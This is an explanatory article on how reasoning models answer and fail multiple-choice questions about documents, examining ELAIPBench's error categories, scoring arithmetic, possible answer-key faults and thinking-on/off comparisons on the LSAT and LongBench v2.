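# How reasoning models fail on multiple-choice questions about documents

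## Document questions, answer options and reasoning models

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a great deal of it. A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it gives a final answer. People use reasoning models to read documents for them, and researchers test how well the models do this. In a common test, the model receives a document, a question about it and a short list of options, usually labelled A to D, and returns the letter or letters of the options it selects.

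Suppose the document is this invented summary of a sleep trial:

> Sixty regular coffee drinkers took part. They took an average of 32 minutes to fall asleep after a cup of coffee at 4 p.m., compared with 20 minutes after a decaffeinated cup. The trial did not record how long they slept.

According to the summary, what effect did the afternoon coffee have?

- A. It shortened the volunteers' total sleep.
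- B. It delayed sleep by 12 minutes on average.
- C. It delayed sleep by 32 minutes on average.
- D. It had no effect, because the volunteers were regular coffee drinkers.

The correct option is B, since 32 minus 20 is 12. The other three are distractors, which are wrong options written to look right. Option C contains a real number from the text but uses it incorrectly. Option D combines a true statement (the volunteers were regular coffee drinkers) with a false one. Option A may well be true of coffee in general, but the summary doesn't support it because the trial did not record total sleep.

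### Why the document decides

Option A is wrong because the question asks what this document supports. Someone who asks what a contract provides wants to know the terms of that contract, even if most contracts provide something else. *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a test built on AI research papers, defines the task as finding every option that is correct based on the paper's content. One of its sample questions has an option that, much like A, may be true but is not supported by the text.

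Human exams work the same way. Candidates for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) must answer from what the passage states or implies, according to the directions in *Reading Comprehension Sample Questions* from LSAC, the council that runs the test. More than one option could conceivably answer the question, so candidates are told to pick the one that does so "most accurately and completely". An LSAT distractor can therefore contain a good deal of truth. One sample passage describes the painter Roy Lichtenstein's work as part of a rebellion against earlier art. An option saying that the passage's author is enthusiastic about the work's rebellious aspects is still wrong, because the passage later argues that rebellion was not the main point.

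A model may still use what it already knows. Readers need background knowledge to understand a technical paper, and Dai and colleagues wrote questions that combine the paper's content with general scientific knowledge. But the model may use that knowledge only to interpret the text, not as a substitute for it. Some test designers enforce this by planting false statements in the passage. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for unsupported model output, describes one such test, FaithEval, in which the right answer is the one consistent with the passage, even where the passage contradicts common sense.

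### The documents

Research papers are one of the main kinds of test material. The papers in ELAIPBench average about 15,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a question may require combining information from several sections. Exam passages, such as those in the LSAT, are only a few paragraphs long, so the difficulty comes from the wording of the passage and the answer options.

Longer documents add the problem of finding the relevant part. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains multiple-choice questions on legal documents, financial and government reports, novels and papers, whose median length is 54,000 words. *MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 39,000 expert-annotated examples from merger agreements. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, includes 2,619 items from *MAUD*. Its sample item consists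 of a segment of an agreement and a question about whether a particular concept is subject to certain exceptions, with only "No" and "Yes" as options.

### One correct option or several

The coffee question is a single-answer question because exactly one option is correct. A multi-answer question has more than one correct option. If option D were "All the volunteers were regular coffee drinkers" and the question asked which statements the summary supports, the correct answer would be both B and D.

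Most tests in this field use exact-set scoring for multi-answer questions, which gives the model credit only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one. If B is one of two correct options, answering B alone scores zero, and so does answering B, C and D. A more lenient rule, the Jaccard index, divides the number of correctly selected options by the number of options that appear in either the model's answer or the correct one, so B alone would score one half.

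The choice of scoring rule can greatly change how well a model appears to do. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on questions with at least two correct options, many of them with more than four options in total. OpenAI's o3 did best under exact-set scoring, with 41.8%, yet 87.5% of the options it selected were correct, and it found 81.2% of the correct ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the gap between the measures comes largely from arithmetic. If a model judges each of four options correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole set right only 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%. At 80% per option, the figure falls to 41%.

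Models in that study also tended to select too few options. Llama 3.1 70B selected about one too few per question on average. Nearly 90% of the options it selected were correct, but it chose the exact set of correct options on 18% of questions. When Xu and colleagues told three models how many options were correct, the models' average exact-set score rose from 33% to 54%. Multi-answer questions therefore partly measure whether a model selects the right number of options, and stating that number in the prompt makes the test considerably easier.

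A score should also be compared with the score expected from blind guessing. With one correct option in four, a guesser is right 25% of the time. ELAIPBench's multi-answer prompt states that two or three of the four options are correct. There are 6 ways to choose two options and 4 ways to choose three, so a guesser picks the right set 10% of the time. Without that hint, the guesser would have to choose among all 15 non-empty sets and would be right less than 7% of the time. So a score of 30% is barely better than chance on single-answer questions but three times chance on multi-answer ones.

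Partial knowledge raises these rates quickly. A model that rules out one option and guesses among the rest scores 33% on single-answer questions. On multi-answer questions it scores 25%, because only four sets of two or three options remain.

### Direct answers and written reasoning

There are three common ways to get an answer from a model. In direct answering, the model gives only the chosen option. Dai and colleagues asked for only the answer and capped the output at 32 tokens, which leaves no room to work anything out in writing. In step-by-step prompting, the user adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", and an ordinary language model writes intermediate steps before it answers. The third way is to use a reasoning model, which needs no such instruction because it is trained to reason at length by default.

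That training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, the reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-Zero was rewarded for accuracy and correct formatting. As training went on, its responses grew longer and it began to reconsider things it had already written, without needing worked examples of rechecking. DeepSeek did add filtered and corrected examples when training R1, and some of the human-sounding style of R1's reasoning may come from them.

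A reasoning model told to reply with a single letter can still write out its reasoning before giving the letter. In one experiment in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models this instruction. To measure their performance without reasoning, Ku had to turn reasoning off through a separate setting, which only two of the eight offered.

A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats a trace as a sequence of sentences. Markers in the output separate it from the final answer, so researchers can examine the two independently. Among Ku's eight models, the five with openly available weights returned the full trace, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only a summary. A summary may leave out an answer that the model reached and then dropped.

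On a document question, a reasoning model usually begins its trace by restating what the question asks. It then picks out passages that seem relevant and judges the options against them, often one at a time. Once it has a provisional answer, it may recheck its work before committing. Marjanović and colleagues found a similar order in R1's traces on four other kinds of task, from mathematics to grammatically confusing sentences. They divided the traces into problem definition, a long first pass ending in an interim answer, a variable number of reconsideration cycles, and a final decision. Other models may differ. The same researchers report that Qwen3 reasons much like R1, but that OpenAI's gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

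The rechecking part is self-verification, and phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" often introduce it. One of R1's traces concerns a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 reached the correct total of three bolts on its first pass. It then reconsidered three times what "half that much" referred to, and got three bolts each time. This used extra tokens but did no harm. On a harder problem, about seating eight people round a table, R1's first pass produced the correct answer, 720, but later passes produced 240 and 480, so the model had to choose among them. Rechecking can repair a mistake in the same way, by adding a right answer to a trace that contains a wrong one.

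Traces vary a lot in how much of this they contain. R1's opening and closing stages stayed about the same length across all tasks, and most of the difference between short and long traces came from the reconsideration cycles.

### What a letter shows

Test designers like multiple choice mainly because a machine can grade it. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914, and says automatic scoring later made it popular in schools. Free-form answers from language models are harder to grade. Bai and colleagues rejected measures that count word overlap with a reference answer because they considered them unreliable, and objected that using another language model as judge can be costly and biased. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a large set of free-form questions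 on research papers, nevertheless relies on model judges and reports high agreement between them and human graders.

Automatic grading can go wrong, especially for reasoning models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that cut off each model's output at the first line break. The reasoning model Qwen3.6 was cut off before it had given an answer. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. When a reasoning model scores very low, it is therefore worth checking for such a fault before concluding that the model reasons badly.

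Even a correctly graded letter doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A model could choose B in the coffee question because it subtracted 20 from 32, or because B looked like the most moderate option. Balepur and colleagues point out that models sometimes beat random guessing when they see only the options. They also cite research in which human readers scored higher on multiple-choice questions when they already knew more about a passage's subject, so the scores overstated their comprehension. The format also never requires a model to produce an answer beyond the options given, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes, but most people who question a model about a document supply no options.

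To compare models' answers with their reasoning, Ku graded the trace for each LSAT question option by option against the official explanations, awarding one point for judging an option correctly and another for giving the right reason. Traces that ended in the correct answer earned 89% of the available points on average, and traces that ended in a wrong answer earned 47%. A correct answer is therefore decent evidence of sound reasoning, though not proof. Some of the missing points reflect options that a trace never discussed. The 47% is perhaps more surprising, since it means that a trace can get a good deal right and still end in the wrong answer.

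Dai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error, which the coffee question can illustrate. In an analytical error, the model misreads or misreasons from the start and never reaches the correct answer. For example, it mistakes the 32 minutes for the delay itself and selects C. In harmful verification, the model reaches the correct answer and then replaces it while rechecking. It calculates 12 minutes and chooses B, but then rereads the text, finds the figure of 32 and switches to C. In answering from prior knowledge, which Dai and colleagues label "overconfidence", the model relies on what it learned in training instead of the document. It selects A because afternoon coffee generally shortens sleep, without checking whether the trial measured that.

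## The ELAIPBench study and its three kinds of error

The ELAIPBench study, which Dai and colleagues posted in October 2025 and revised in January 2026, includes a short analysis that divides errors into analytical error, harmful verification and "overconfidence". Dai and colleagues mainly aimed to build a test of research-paper comprehension hard enough that strong models would fail it. Since the three categories describe failures on that test, their significance depends on how people wrote and marked its questions.

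### How the questions were written

Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people who had published AI research, most of them master's or doctoral students. They produced 403 questions on 137 papers about machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Of these questions, 88 are single-answer and 315 are multi-answer. The work took six months and cost about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000).

Ten of the recruits wrote questions, four checked evidence and six tried to answer them. A writer picked a paper they knew well but not a famous one, so that models couldn't rely on having memorised it. The writer then supplied a question, four options, the correct answer and word-for-word excerpts supporting it. The guidelines ruled out questions that a keyword search could answer and asked for distractors containing partial truths.

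Each question then went to three smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and GLM-4-Flash. If any of them answered correctly, the writer had to make the question harder, and 67% of questions failed this check at first. Next, an evidence verifier tried to answer from the excerpts alone. If the verifier succeeded, both the verifier and the writer earned a bonus of 30 yuan. Otherwise, neither earned anything and the question went back for revision. At first, 38% of questions failed this check.

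Finally, an answer verifier attempted the question with the full paper but without the excerpts, and the result fixed both the difficulty label and the pay:

- A correct answer within 20 minutes made the question "easy". The verifier got 30 yuan and the writer got no bonus.
- A correct answer after 20 minutes made it "moderate". The writer got 30 yuan.
- A wrong answer made it "hard". The writer got 60 yuan.

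Writers therefore earned most when a colleague got their question wrong. This is a good way to get difficult questions, but it can also reward mistakes in the answer key (the list of options that count as correct). If the key is wrong, a competent verifier will probably disagree with it, and the question is then labeled "hard" and earns its writer the top bonus. The evidence check is the main protection against this. Dai and colleagues describe no review of the key when the answer verifier disagreed with it.

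### What the models scored

Dai and colleagues tested seven ordinary models and seven reasoning models. They tested the ordinary models twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking for step-by-step thinking. The table below gives the most useful results, with the human verifiers for comparison. The percentages come from the study, and the question counts come from multiplying those percentages by the number of questions in each group.

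| Model and mode | All (403) | Single-answer (88) | Multi-answer (315) | Easy (85) | Moderate (109) | Hard (209) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 161 (39.95%) | 29 | 132 | 73 | 86 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 120 (29.78%) | 29 | 91 | 72 | 46 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 104 (25.81%) | 28 | 76 | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| GPT-5, direct | 156 (38.71%) | 28 | 128 | 73 | 81 | 2 |
| GPT-5, step by step | 142 (35.24%) | 20 | 122 | 73 | 68 | 1 |
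| GPT-5, thinking | 150 (37.22%) | 41 | 109 | 71 | 77 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 39 (9.68%) | 11 | 28 | 27 | 12 | 0 |
| Human verifiers | 194 (48.14%) | 50 | 144 | 85 | 109 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model answering directly, scored highest. Asking it to think step by step lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points, and the related reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did worse still. Six of the seven ordinary models lost accuracy with step-by-step prompting, and the exception, Qwen3-8B, answered only two more questions correctly. Dai and colleagues call this pattern "reasoning paralysis". The term covers any drop in accuracy that accompanies written reasoning, so the name is a little misleading in suggesting a model that can't decide.

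With step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V3 had a net loss of 41 correct answers, 40 on moderate questions and one on an easy question. All 41 were on multi-answer questions, and its single-answer score didn't change. Across all seven ordinary models, step-by-step prompting lowered the number of correct answers by 192 on moderate questions and raised it by one on easy questions.

Exact-set scoring may explain part of the difference between question types, because one wrong judgement about an option is enough to score zero. DeepSeek-V3's multi-answer score fell from 132 to 91, which is 69% of 132. If its judgements on the four options are independent, a net loss of only about 9% of correct judgements per option would be enough to produce that whole drop, because 0.91⁴ is about 0.69. But scoring can't explain everything, because Llama 3.3 70B did worse on both question types.

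The split between easy and moderate is harder to explain. The labels record only how long one person took. Moderate questions may well require combining information from more of the paper, but the study doesn't test this. It also reports that the models' reasoning was about the same length at every difficulty level.

GPT-5 shows a different pattern. With thinking, it got 13 more single-answer questions right (31.82% rose to 46.59%) and 19 fewer multi-answer questions (40.63% fell to 34.60%). The net loss of six questions is too small to be evidence that thinking lowers GPT-5's accuracy overall. At least 32 answers must have changed between the two runs, and 32 coin tosses quite often split 19 to 13 or more unevenly. Thinking may help GPT-5 with single-answer questions and hurt it with multi-answer ones, but even this is tentative because the study had only 88 single-answer questions.

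It is also unclear whether "GPT-5, direct" answered without reasoning. Dai and colleagues list it as an ordinary model, but GPT-5 can reason before answering, and they don't explain how they prevented this. If it did some unseen reasoning in the direct condition, the comparison is only between more reasoning and less.

DeepSeek-V3's drop is much harder to attribute to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where it answered entirely different questions correctly in the two conditions, a net loss of 41 correct answers would be about 2.4 standard errors from zero. The two runs surely shared many correct answers, which makes the drop even more significant.

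Smaller differences are less reliable because some of the study's reported figures are inconsistent. Dai and colleagues say they report the mean of three runs, but every total in their table corresponds to a whole number of questions. Averages of three runs should often include a third or two thirds of a question, so the table probably reports single runs. The row for GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting gives 102 correct answers in total, but its single-answer and multi-answer questions add up to only 82. The percentages for papers on language processing fit a group of 205 questions, but the study lists 220. These problems don't affect the DeepSeek and GPT-5 rows above, whose totals match the breakdowns by question type and by difficulty.

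### The human score

Dai and colleagues write that human experts achieved "only 48.14% accuracy within 20 minutes". That figure is 194 of 403 questions, the 85 labelled easy plus the 109 labelled moderate. But by definition the verifiers took longer than 20 minutes over the moderate questions, so they got 85 right, or 21%, within the time limit.

The same definitions give the human verifiers 100% on easy and moderate questions and 0% on hard ones. The study's observation that no model beat the experts on easy or moderate questions therefore follows from the definitions.

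The scores of 48% for people and 40% for models also don't fairly measure the gap between them. Three language models had already answered every question incorrectly before a human verifier saw it, and no comparable filter removed questions that people found easy, so the comparison favours the humans. On the other hand, the human score appears to rest on a single attempt at each question by one of six people, working under time pressure and sometimes outside their own speciality, so another group of experts might score quite differently.

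### The 209 hard questions

More than half of the benchmark consists of hard questions, on which models did far worse than guessing. The hard set contains 38 single-answer questions, each with a one-in-four chance of being guessed correctly, and 171 multi-answer questions, each with a one-in-ten chance. A guesser would get about 27 right, give or take 5. In 21 runs, with models ranging from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, no model got more than two right in any condition.

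A model that guessed would get some questions right by luck. To score this far below chance, a model must consistently favor the wrong options. There are two plausible reasons for this.

Selection is one possible explanation for why Qwen3-8B, answering directly, got none of the 209 hard questions right, but it is probably not enough by itself. The question writers revised their questions until three models failed, and the hard set contains only those that a person then also got wrong. A very good distractor might fool everyone. But the easy and moderate questions went through the same model filter, and Qwen3-8B got 59 of the 85 easy ones and 84 of the 109 moderate ones (77%) right. The hard questions differ from the moderate ones only in that one person answered them wrongly instead of slowly.

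The other possible explanation is faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, a human verifier who reads the paper correctly is marked wrong, and the question is labeled "hard". Every model that reads the paper correctly is then marked wrong too. This would explain both the scores and why they drop sharply at exactly this label.

The way the questions were made would also tend to raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. At the first attempt, 33% of drafts passed the three-model check. Suppose that 5% of all drafts had a wrong key, and that all of these passed because the models' sensible answers didn't match it. They would then make up about 15% of the drafts that passed, before the evidence check removed any. The 5% is invented, but the same effect occurs in any test that keeps the questions models get "wrong".

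At least one of the sample questions that Dai and colleagues print seems to have a wrong answer key. It asks how best to limit the damage from poor retrieval in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. The key accepts options B and D. Option B is to combine the model's own knowledge with the retrieved text and resolve conflicts between them. Option D is to let the model answer from its own knowledge and then use the documents as a check, "without actively integrating conflicting information".

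The source paper, *Astute RAG* (2024), proposes a method for handling such conflicts explicitly. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes the method's steps: the model writes passages from its own knowledge, merges them with the retrieved ones, looks for conflicts, filters out what seems unreliable, and chooses among the resulting answers. The method matches B and is close to the opposite of D. If B is the only correct option, the question has no acceptable answer, because models are told in the prompt that two or three options are correct.

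A second answer key is at least debatable, in the question that the study uses to illustrate harmful verification. The question asks which parameters are hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose, not values that a model learns) in the experiments of *IRCAN* (2024). The key lists three, while the model chose only the two that *IRCAN* varies in its appendix on the effect of the hyperparameters. The third is a threshold, which many researchers would also call a hyperparameter, so neither the key nor the model's answer is clearly wrong.

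Two doubtful keys are too few to estimate how many of the 209 are faulty. Faulty keys could explain the scores on their own only if nearly all of the hard questions had one, even though an evidence verifier arrived at the keyed answer every time. That seems implausible. Perhaps the hard set combines faulty keys with unusually effective distractors, or there was some further selection that the study doesn't mention. The simplest test would be to have new experts answer the hard questions without seeing the key.

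Outsiders can already do part of this. The public release includes each question's answer, an evidence passage and the full text of the paper, according to *ELAIPBench Dataset*, its page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The page lists no difficulty label, so someone rechecking the answers would have to go through all 403 questions without knowing which 209 are suspicious.

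On the other 194 questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 82% answering directly and 61% with step-by-step prompting, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 53%. GPT-5 scored 79% directly and 76% with thinking. The low overall scores therefore come mostly from the hard set, but the drop that Dai and colleagues call reasoning paralysis looks even larger without the hard questions.

### Did the reasoning models run out of space?

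The reasoning models may simply have run out of tokens on some questions. Dai and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens of output for step-by-step prompting and say they used the same settings for reasoning models. An ordinary model rarely needs that many to discuss four options, but a reasoning model can easily use more. If it reaches the limit before stating an answer, it scores zero on that question, even if its reasoning was sound until then.

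QwQ-32B is the model most likely to have been affected. It wrote the longest traces among the reasoning models that the study compared on length, and it had the lowest score, 9.68%. Blind guessing on the whole benchmark would give about 13%. QwQ-32B fell short of that because of the hard questions, on which every model scored almost nothing, but it beat guessing on the rest. Its weakness is clearer on the easy questions, where it got 27 of 85 right, while Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model of about the same size, got 70.

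The reasoning models fell into two groups on the easy questions. GPT-5 with thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini got between 67 and 73 right, similar to the better ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B got between 27 and 52. Step-by-step prompting, by contrast, had almost no effect on easy questions. An output limit would produce this sort of result, because it can spoil answers to easy and difficult questions alike. A fault in the program that extracts the final letters would also produce it, like the fault that wiped out most of a Qwen model's score in the cybersecurity audit described earlier.

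This remains a suspicion because the study doesn't report how many responses ended without an answer, which would confirm it or rule it out, and hosted models don't all apply output limits in the same way. But the possibility makes the fall from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 weak evidence that reasoning itself hurts performance. The fall within DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence, since the same model was tested both times and was much less likely to reach the limit.

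A token limit would also affect two of the study's other findings. Dai and colleagues report that longer traces didn't go with higher accuracy, and that reasoning models wrote about as much for easy questions as for hard ones. If many traces stopped at the same 4,096 tokens, the longest traces would be the ones without answers, and trace lengths would vary less.

### Thirty wrong answers

To find out why reasoning hurt, Dai and colleagues drew 30 wrongly answered questions at random from the results for step-by-step prompting and for reasoning models. They read the outputs by hand and sorted the errors into the three categories. Harmful verification accounted for over half of the errors in every reasoning setting, and they concluded that it was the main reason for the poor results. They also estimated that self-verification takes up about half of a reasoning model's trace.

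It isn't clear whether they read 30 answers in all or 30 for each model. They present the results model by model, which would make little sense with only two or three answers each, so 30 per model is perhaps more likely. If they read 30 in all, "over half" could mean as few as 16, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

ELAIPBench doesn't report how many people sorted the errors or how often they agreed. Agreement matters because the categories require judgement. For example, if a model misreads the text because of what it learned in training, a reader could reasonably call that either an analytical error or overconfidence.

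The wrong answers also come mostly from the hard questions, which are the questionable part of the benchmark. Hard questions accounted for 207 of 283 wrong answers (73%) for DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step prompting, and 207 of 253 (82%) for GPT-5 with thinking. A random sample of these wrong answers would therefore come mostly from hard questions, and if the answer key is wrong, a "harmful" change of mind may be a good one.

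The finding of over half is hard to reconcile with the accuracy table. Suppose it held for DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step prompting. At least 142 of its 283 wrong answers would have been correct at some point before the model changed them. Only 76 of its wrong answers were outside the hard set, so at least 66 of the 142 would be on hard questions. But the same model got only two hard questions right when it answered directly. Reasoning can find answers that a direct response misses, but it is hard to believe that the model found at least 66 correct answers to hard questions and discarded them all, yet kept two others.

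More likely, the readers used a looser definition of harmful verification than the one the study states. In the study's example, the model accepts one correct option and then rejects it before judging the other three, so it never reaches the complete correct answer. Counting every such reversal would raise the share, particularly on multi-answer questions, where there are more correct judgements to reverse. Wavering over one option is a real behaviour, but it differs from reaching the complete answer and then abandoning it.

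A more basic limit is that a sample of wrong answers leaves out the answers that checking corrected. For example, a model might have 70 of 100 answers right before it checks its work, then change 12 of those to wrong answers and correct 20 others, finishing with 78 right and 22 wrong. Harmful verification would account for 12 of the 22 errors, or 55%, even though checking raised the score by eight points. Dai and colleagues didn't count the corrected answers, so their sample can't show that checking lowers accuracy overall.

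The study does not fully support its headline claims. It gives fairly good evidence that asking some ordinary models to reason step by step made them worse at selecting the exact set of correct options. It suggests that GPT-5's thinking may help on single-answer questions. Its traces also show that models sometimes reason themselves out of a correct judgement. But it doesn't establish how common the three kinds of error are, or whether reasoning models would do better if they checked their work less. The categories are best treated as descriptions of how a model can go wrong, to be tested with better evidence.

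### A later result

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would score. A later result shows that how a model is used can matter about as much as whether it reasons. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSPEX*, tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort on all 403 questions. AgentSPEX is a language for writing a task as a fixed sequence of steps. A separate program runs the steps and controls what information the model receives at each one.

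With this arrangement, GPT-5 scored 43.7%. When the researchers put the same workflow into the prompt and left the model to follow it on its own, it scored 33.8%. They suggest that the model did worse because it had to interpret the workflow and reason about the paper at the same time, and that carrying the full history from step to step may also have hurt. The 9.9-point gap is substantial, but they didn't test these explanations separately on ELAIPBench.

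Wang and colleagues also list a score of 37.22% for GPT-5 reasoning from a single prompt. They probably took it from the original study, which reports the same score for GPT-5 with thinking. If so, their reported improvement of 6.5 points over that score compares runs from two different experiments, perhaps with different output limits.

The new score doesn't resolve the doubts about the hard questions either. A system that got every easy and moderate question right and every hard one wrong would score 48.1%, so a total at or below that doesn't show that a model has solved any hard questions.

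## Whether thinking first raises or lowers accuracy

In the ELAIPBench study, most models scored lower when they reasoned in writing before answering. Most other tests on written material found higher scores with reasoning. Not all of these comparisons are good evidence about reasoning, because some are between models that also differ in other ways.

### Comparing a model with itself

When a model lets users switch off its reasoning, which vendors usually call "thinking", a researcher can give it the same questions twice, once with thinking and once without. A question that the model gets wrong without thinking and right with it is a rescue. A question that it gets right without thinking and wrong with it is a harm. All other questions leave the score unchanged, so:

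change in accuracy = (rescues − harms) ÷ number of questions

If thinking first corrects 12 wrong answers (rescues) and spoils 5 right ones (harms) on 100 questions, accuracy rises by 7 percentage points. Accuracy would also rise by 7 points with 40 rescues and 33 harms, even though thinking would spoil a third of the answers. Rescues and harms should be counted separately because the overall scores with and without thinking could be the same in both cases.

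The counts also make it easier to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. If thinking had no effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a rescue or a harm. Among 17 changed answers, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would then occur about 14% of the time, so this invented result would be weak evidence that thinking helped.

A harm in this sense can occur without harmful verification. In the run with thinking, the model may simply misread the document and never reach the correct answer.

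Comparing two different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, is weaker evidence than turning reasoning on and off in one model, because the two also differ in their training. If R1 does worse, the cause could be its reasoning, a weaker grasp of long texts, or answers formatted in a way the grader misses. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical images, leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its on/off comparison for this reason. Testing one model with and without step-by-step prompting avoids this problem, but it doesn't test trained reasoning.

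### The LSAT experiment

Ku ran the paired comparison on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, using 1,037 questions from ten past LSATs. Of these, 633 are logical reasoning questions, each about a short argument, and 404 are reading comprehension questions.

| Model | Questions | Thinking off | Thinking on | Rescues | Harms | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | All | 95.5% | 98.8% | 38 | 3 | +3.4 |
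| GPT-5 | Logical reasoning | 95.3% | 99.1% | 26 | 2 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5 | Reading comprehension | 95.8% | 98.5% | 12 | 1 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | All | 95.4% | 97.9% | 33 | 7 | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Logical reasoning | 94.0% | 97.9% | 28 | 3 | +3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Reading comprehension | 97.5% | 97.8% | 5 | 4 | +0.2 |

The gains look small because both models were already close to a perfect score, but GPT-5 made 47 mistakes without thinking and only 12 with it, and Opus 4 went from 48 to 22. These drops are very unlikely to be luck. GPT-5 got 38 questions right only with thinking and 3 only without it, and coin tosses would produce a split that uneven about once in 100 million tries. For Opus 4 the split was 33 to 7, which coin tosses would match about once in 24,000 tries.

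Thinking first turned a few correct answers into wrong ones, but this could easily be ordinary variation between runs. The models lost about as many correct answers when Ku left thinking on and shuffled the answer options. GPT-5 lost three correct answers and gained two, while Opus 4 lost five and gained six.

Almost all of Opus 4's gain from thinking came from logical reasoning. On reading comprehension, which is closer to the document questions people ask in practice, thinking corrected five wrong answers but made four right ones wrong, raising accuracy by only 0.2 points. Ku suggests that thinking helps logical inference more than text comprehension. That may be right, but GPT-5's results support it less, since thinking corrected 12 of its reading comprehension answers and made one wrong. Opus 4 also had little room to improve. Without thinking, it missed only about 10 of the 404 reading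 questions, and thinking corrected half of those.

The 1,037 questions are also older than the models, which may have seen them in training. Ku repeated the experiment on the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, which is too recent to have been in any of the models' training data. Thinking corrected four of GPT-5's answers and six of Opus 4's, and it didn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones. Only one of the corrected answers for each model was on reading comprehension. Exposure to the older tests would probably shrink the measured benefit of thinking, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to work it out.

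With thinking turned off, the models may still have reasoned a little in their visible replies. The thinking-on scores match those from a prompt that asks "What is the answer?" without forbidding an explanation. If the thinking-off runs used the same prompt, any such reasoning would make the measured gains from thinking too low.

The experiment gives strong evidence that thinking helped these two models on short texts with one correct option. It provides little evidence about long documents, because an LSAT passage is so short that the model hardly has to search for anything.

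### LongBench v2

The documents in LongBench v2 are much longer. Bai and colleagues released the benchmark in December 2024 with 503 questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Contributors wrote questions about files they had read or used. A reviewer then tried each question, looked at the contributor's answer and evidence, and could reject the question if the answer was wrong.

The reviewers, whom Bai and colleagues call human experts, scored 53.7%. They could reply "I don't know" after 15 minutes and did so on 8% of questions. They also sent back questions they had answered correctly within three minutes, so they would score higher on ordinary questions about the same documents.

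OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the best score at the time, 57.7%. The best direct answering score was 50.1%, from GPT-4o. Bai and colleagues concluded that more reasoning was a natural way to improve on long documents. This was a sensible guess, but the gap could also reflect other differences between the two models. Their step-by-step results were better evidence, since nine of the ten open models they tested improved and the average gain was 3.4 points.

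The benchmark's leaderboard later added three Qwen3 models from Alibaba that can run with thinking on or off. With thinking on, each could use about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The last three columns below show the gain from thinking by document length.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Under 32,000 words | 32,000–128,000 words | Over 128,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 40.4% | 50.1% | +12.7 | +7.4 | +9.7 |
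| Qwen3-32B | 38.8% | 49.2% | +19.4 | +3.0 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.6% | 42.5% | +17.0 | +3.9 | +10.2 |

Thinking raised all three scores by about ten points and helped at every length. Bai and colleagues list only the totals, so it is unknown how many wrong answers thinking corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. For Qwen3-235B, the totals work out to 203 correct answers without thinking and 252 with it. Even if the two runs had no correct answers in common, the gain of 49 would be about 2.3 standard errors above zero.

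The gap between a reasoning model and an ordinary one can depend on how the ordinary one is prompted, as a later pair of Qwen3-235B models on the leaderboard shows. Alibaba released both in July 2025. The reasoning version scored 60.6%, and the ordinary version scored 46.7% when it answered directly. With a step-by-step prompt, the ordinary version reached 58.3%, which cut the gap from 13.9 points to 2.3. Little of the original gap therefore needs to be explained by special training.

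### Current scores and the 416-question version

Scores have risen considerably since then. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on all 503 questions. Opus 4.5 scored 68.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8%. When the models had to search the document for relevant passages and keep their working text short, Opus 4.5's score fell to 67.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose to 72.6%.

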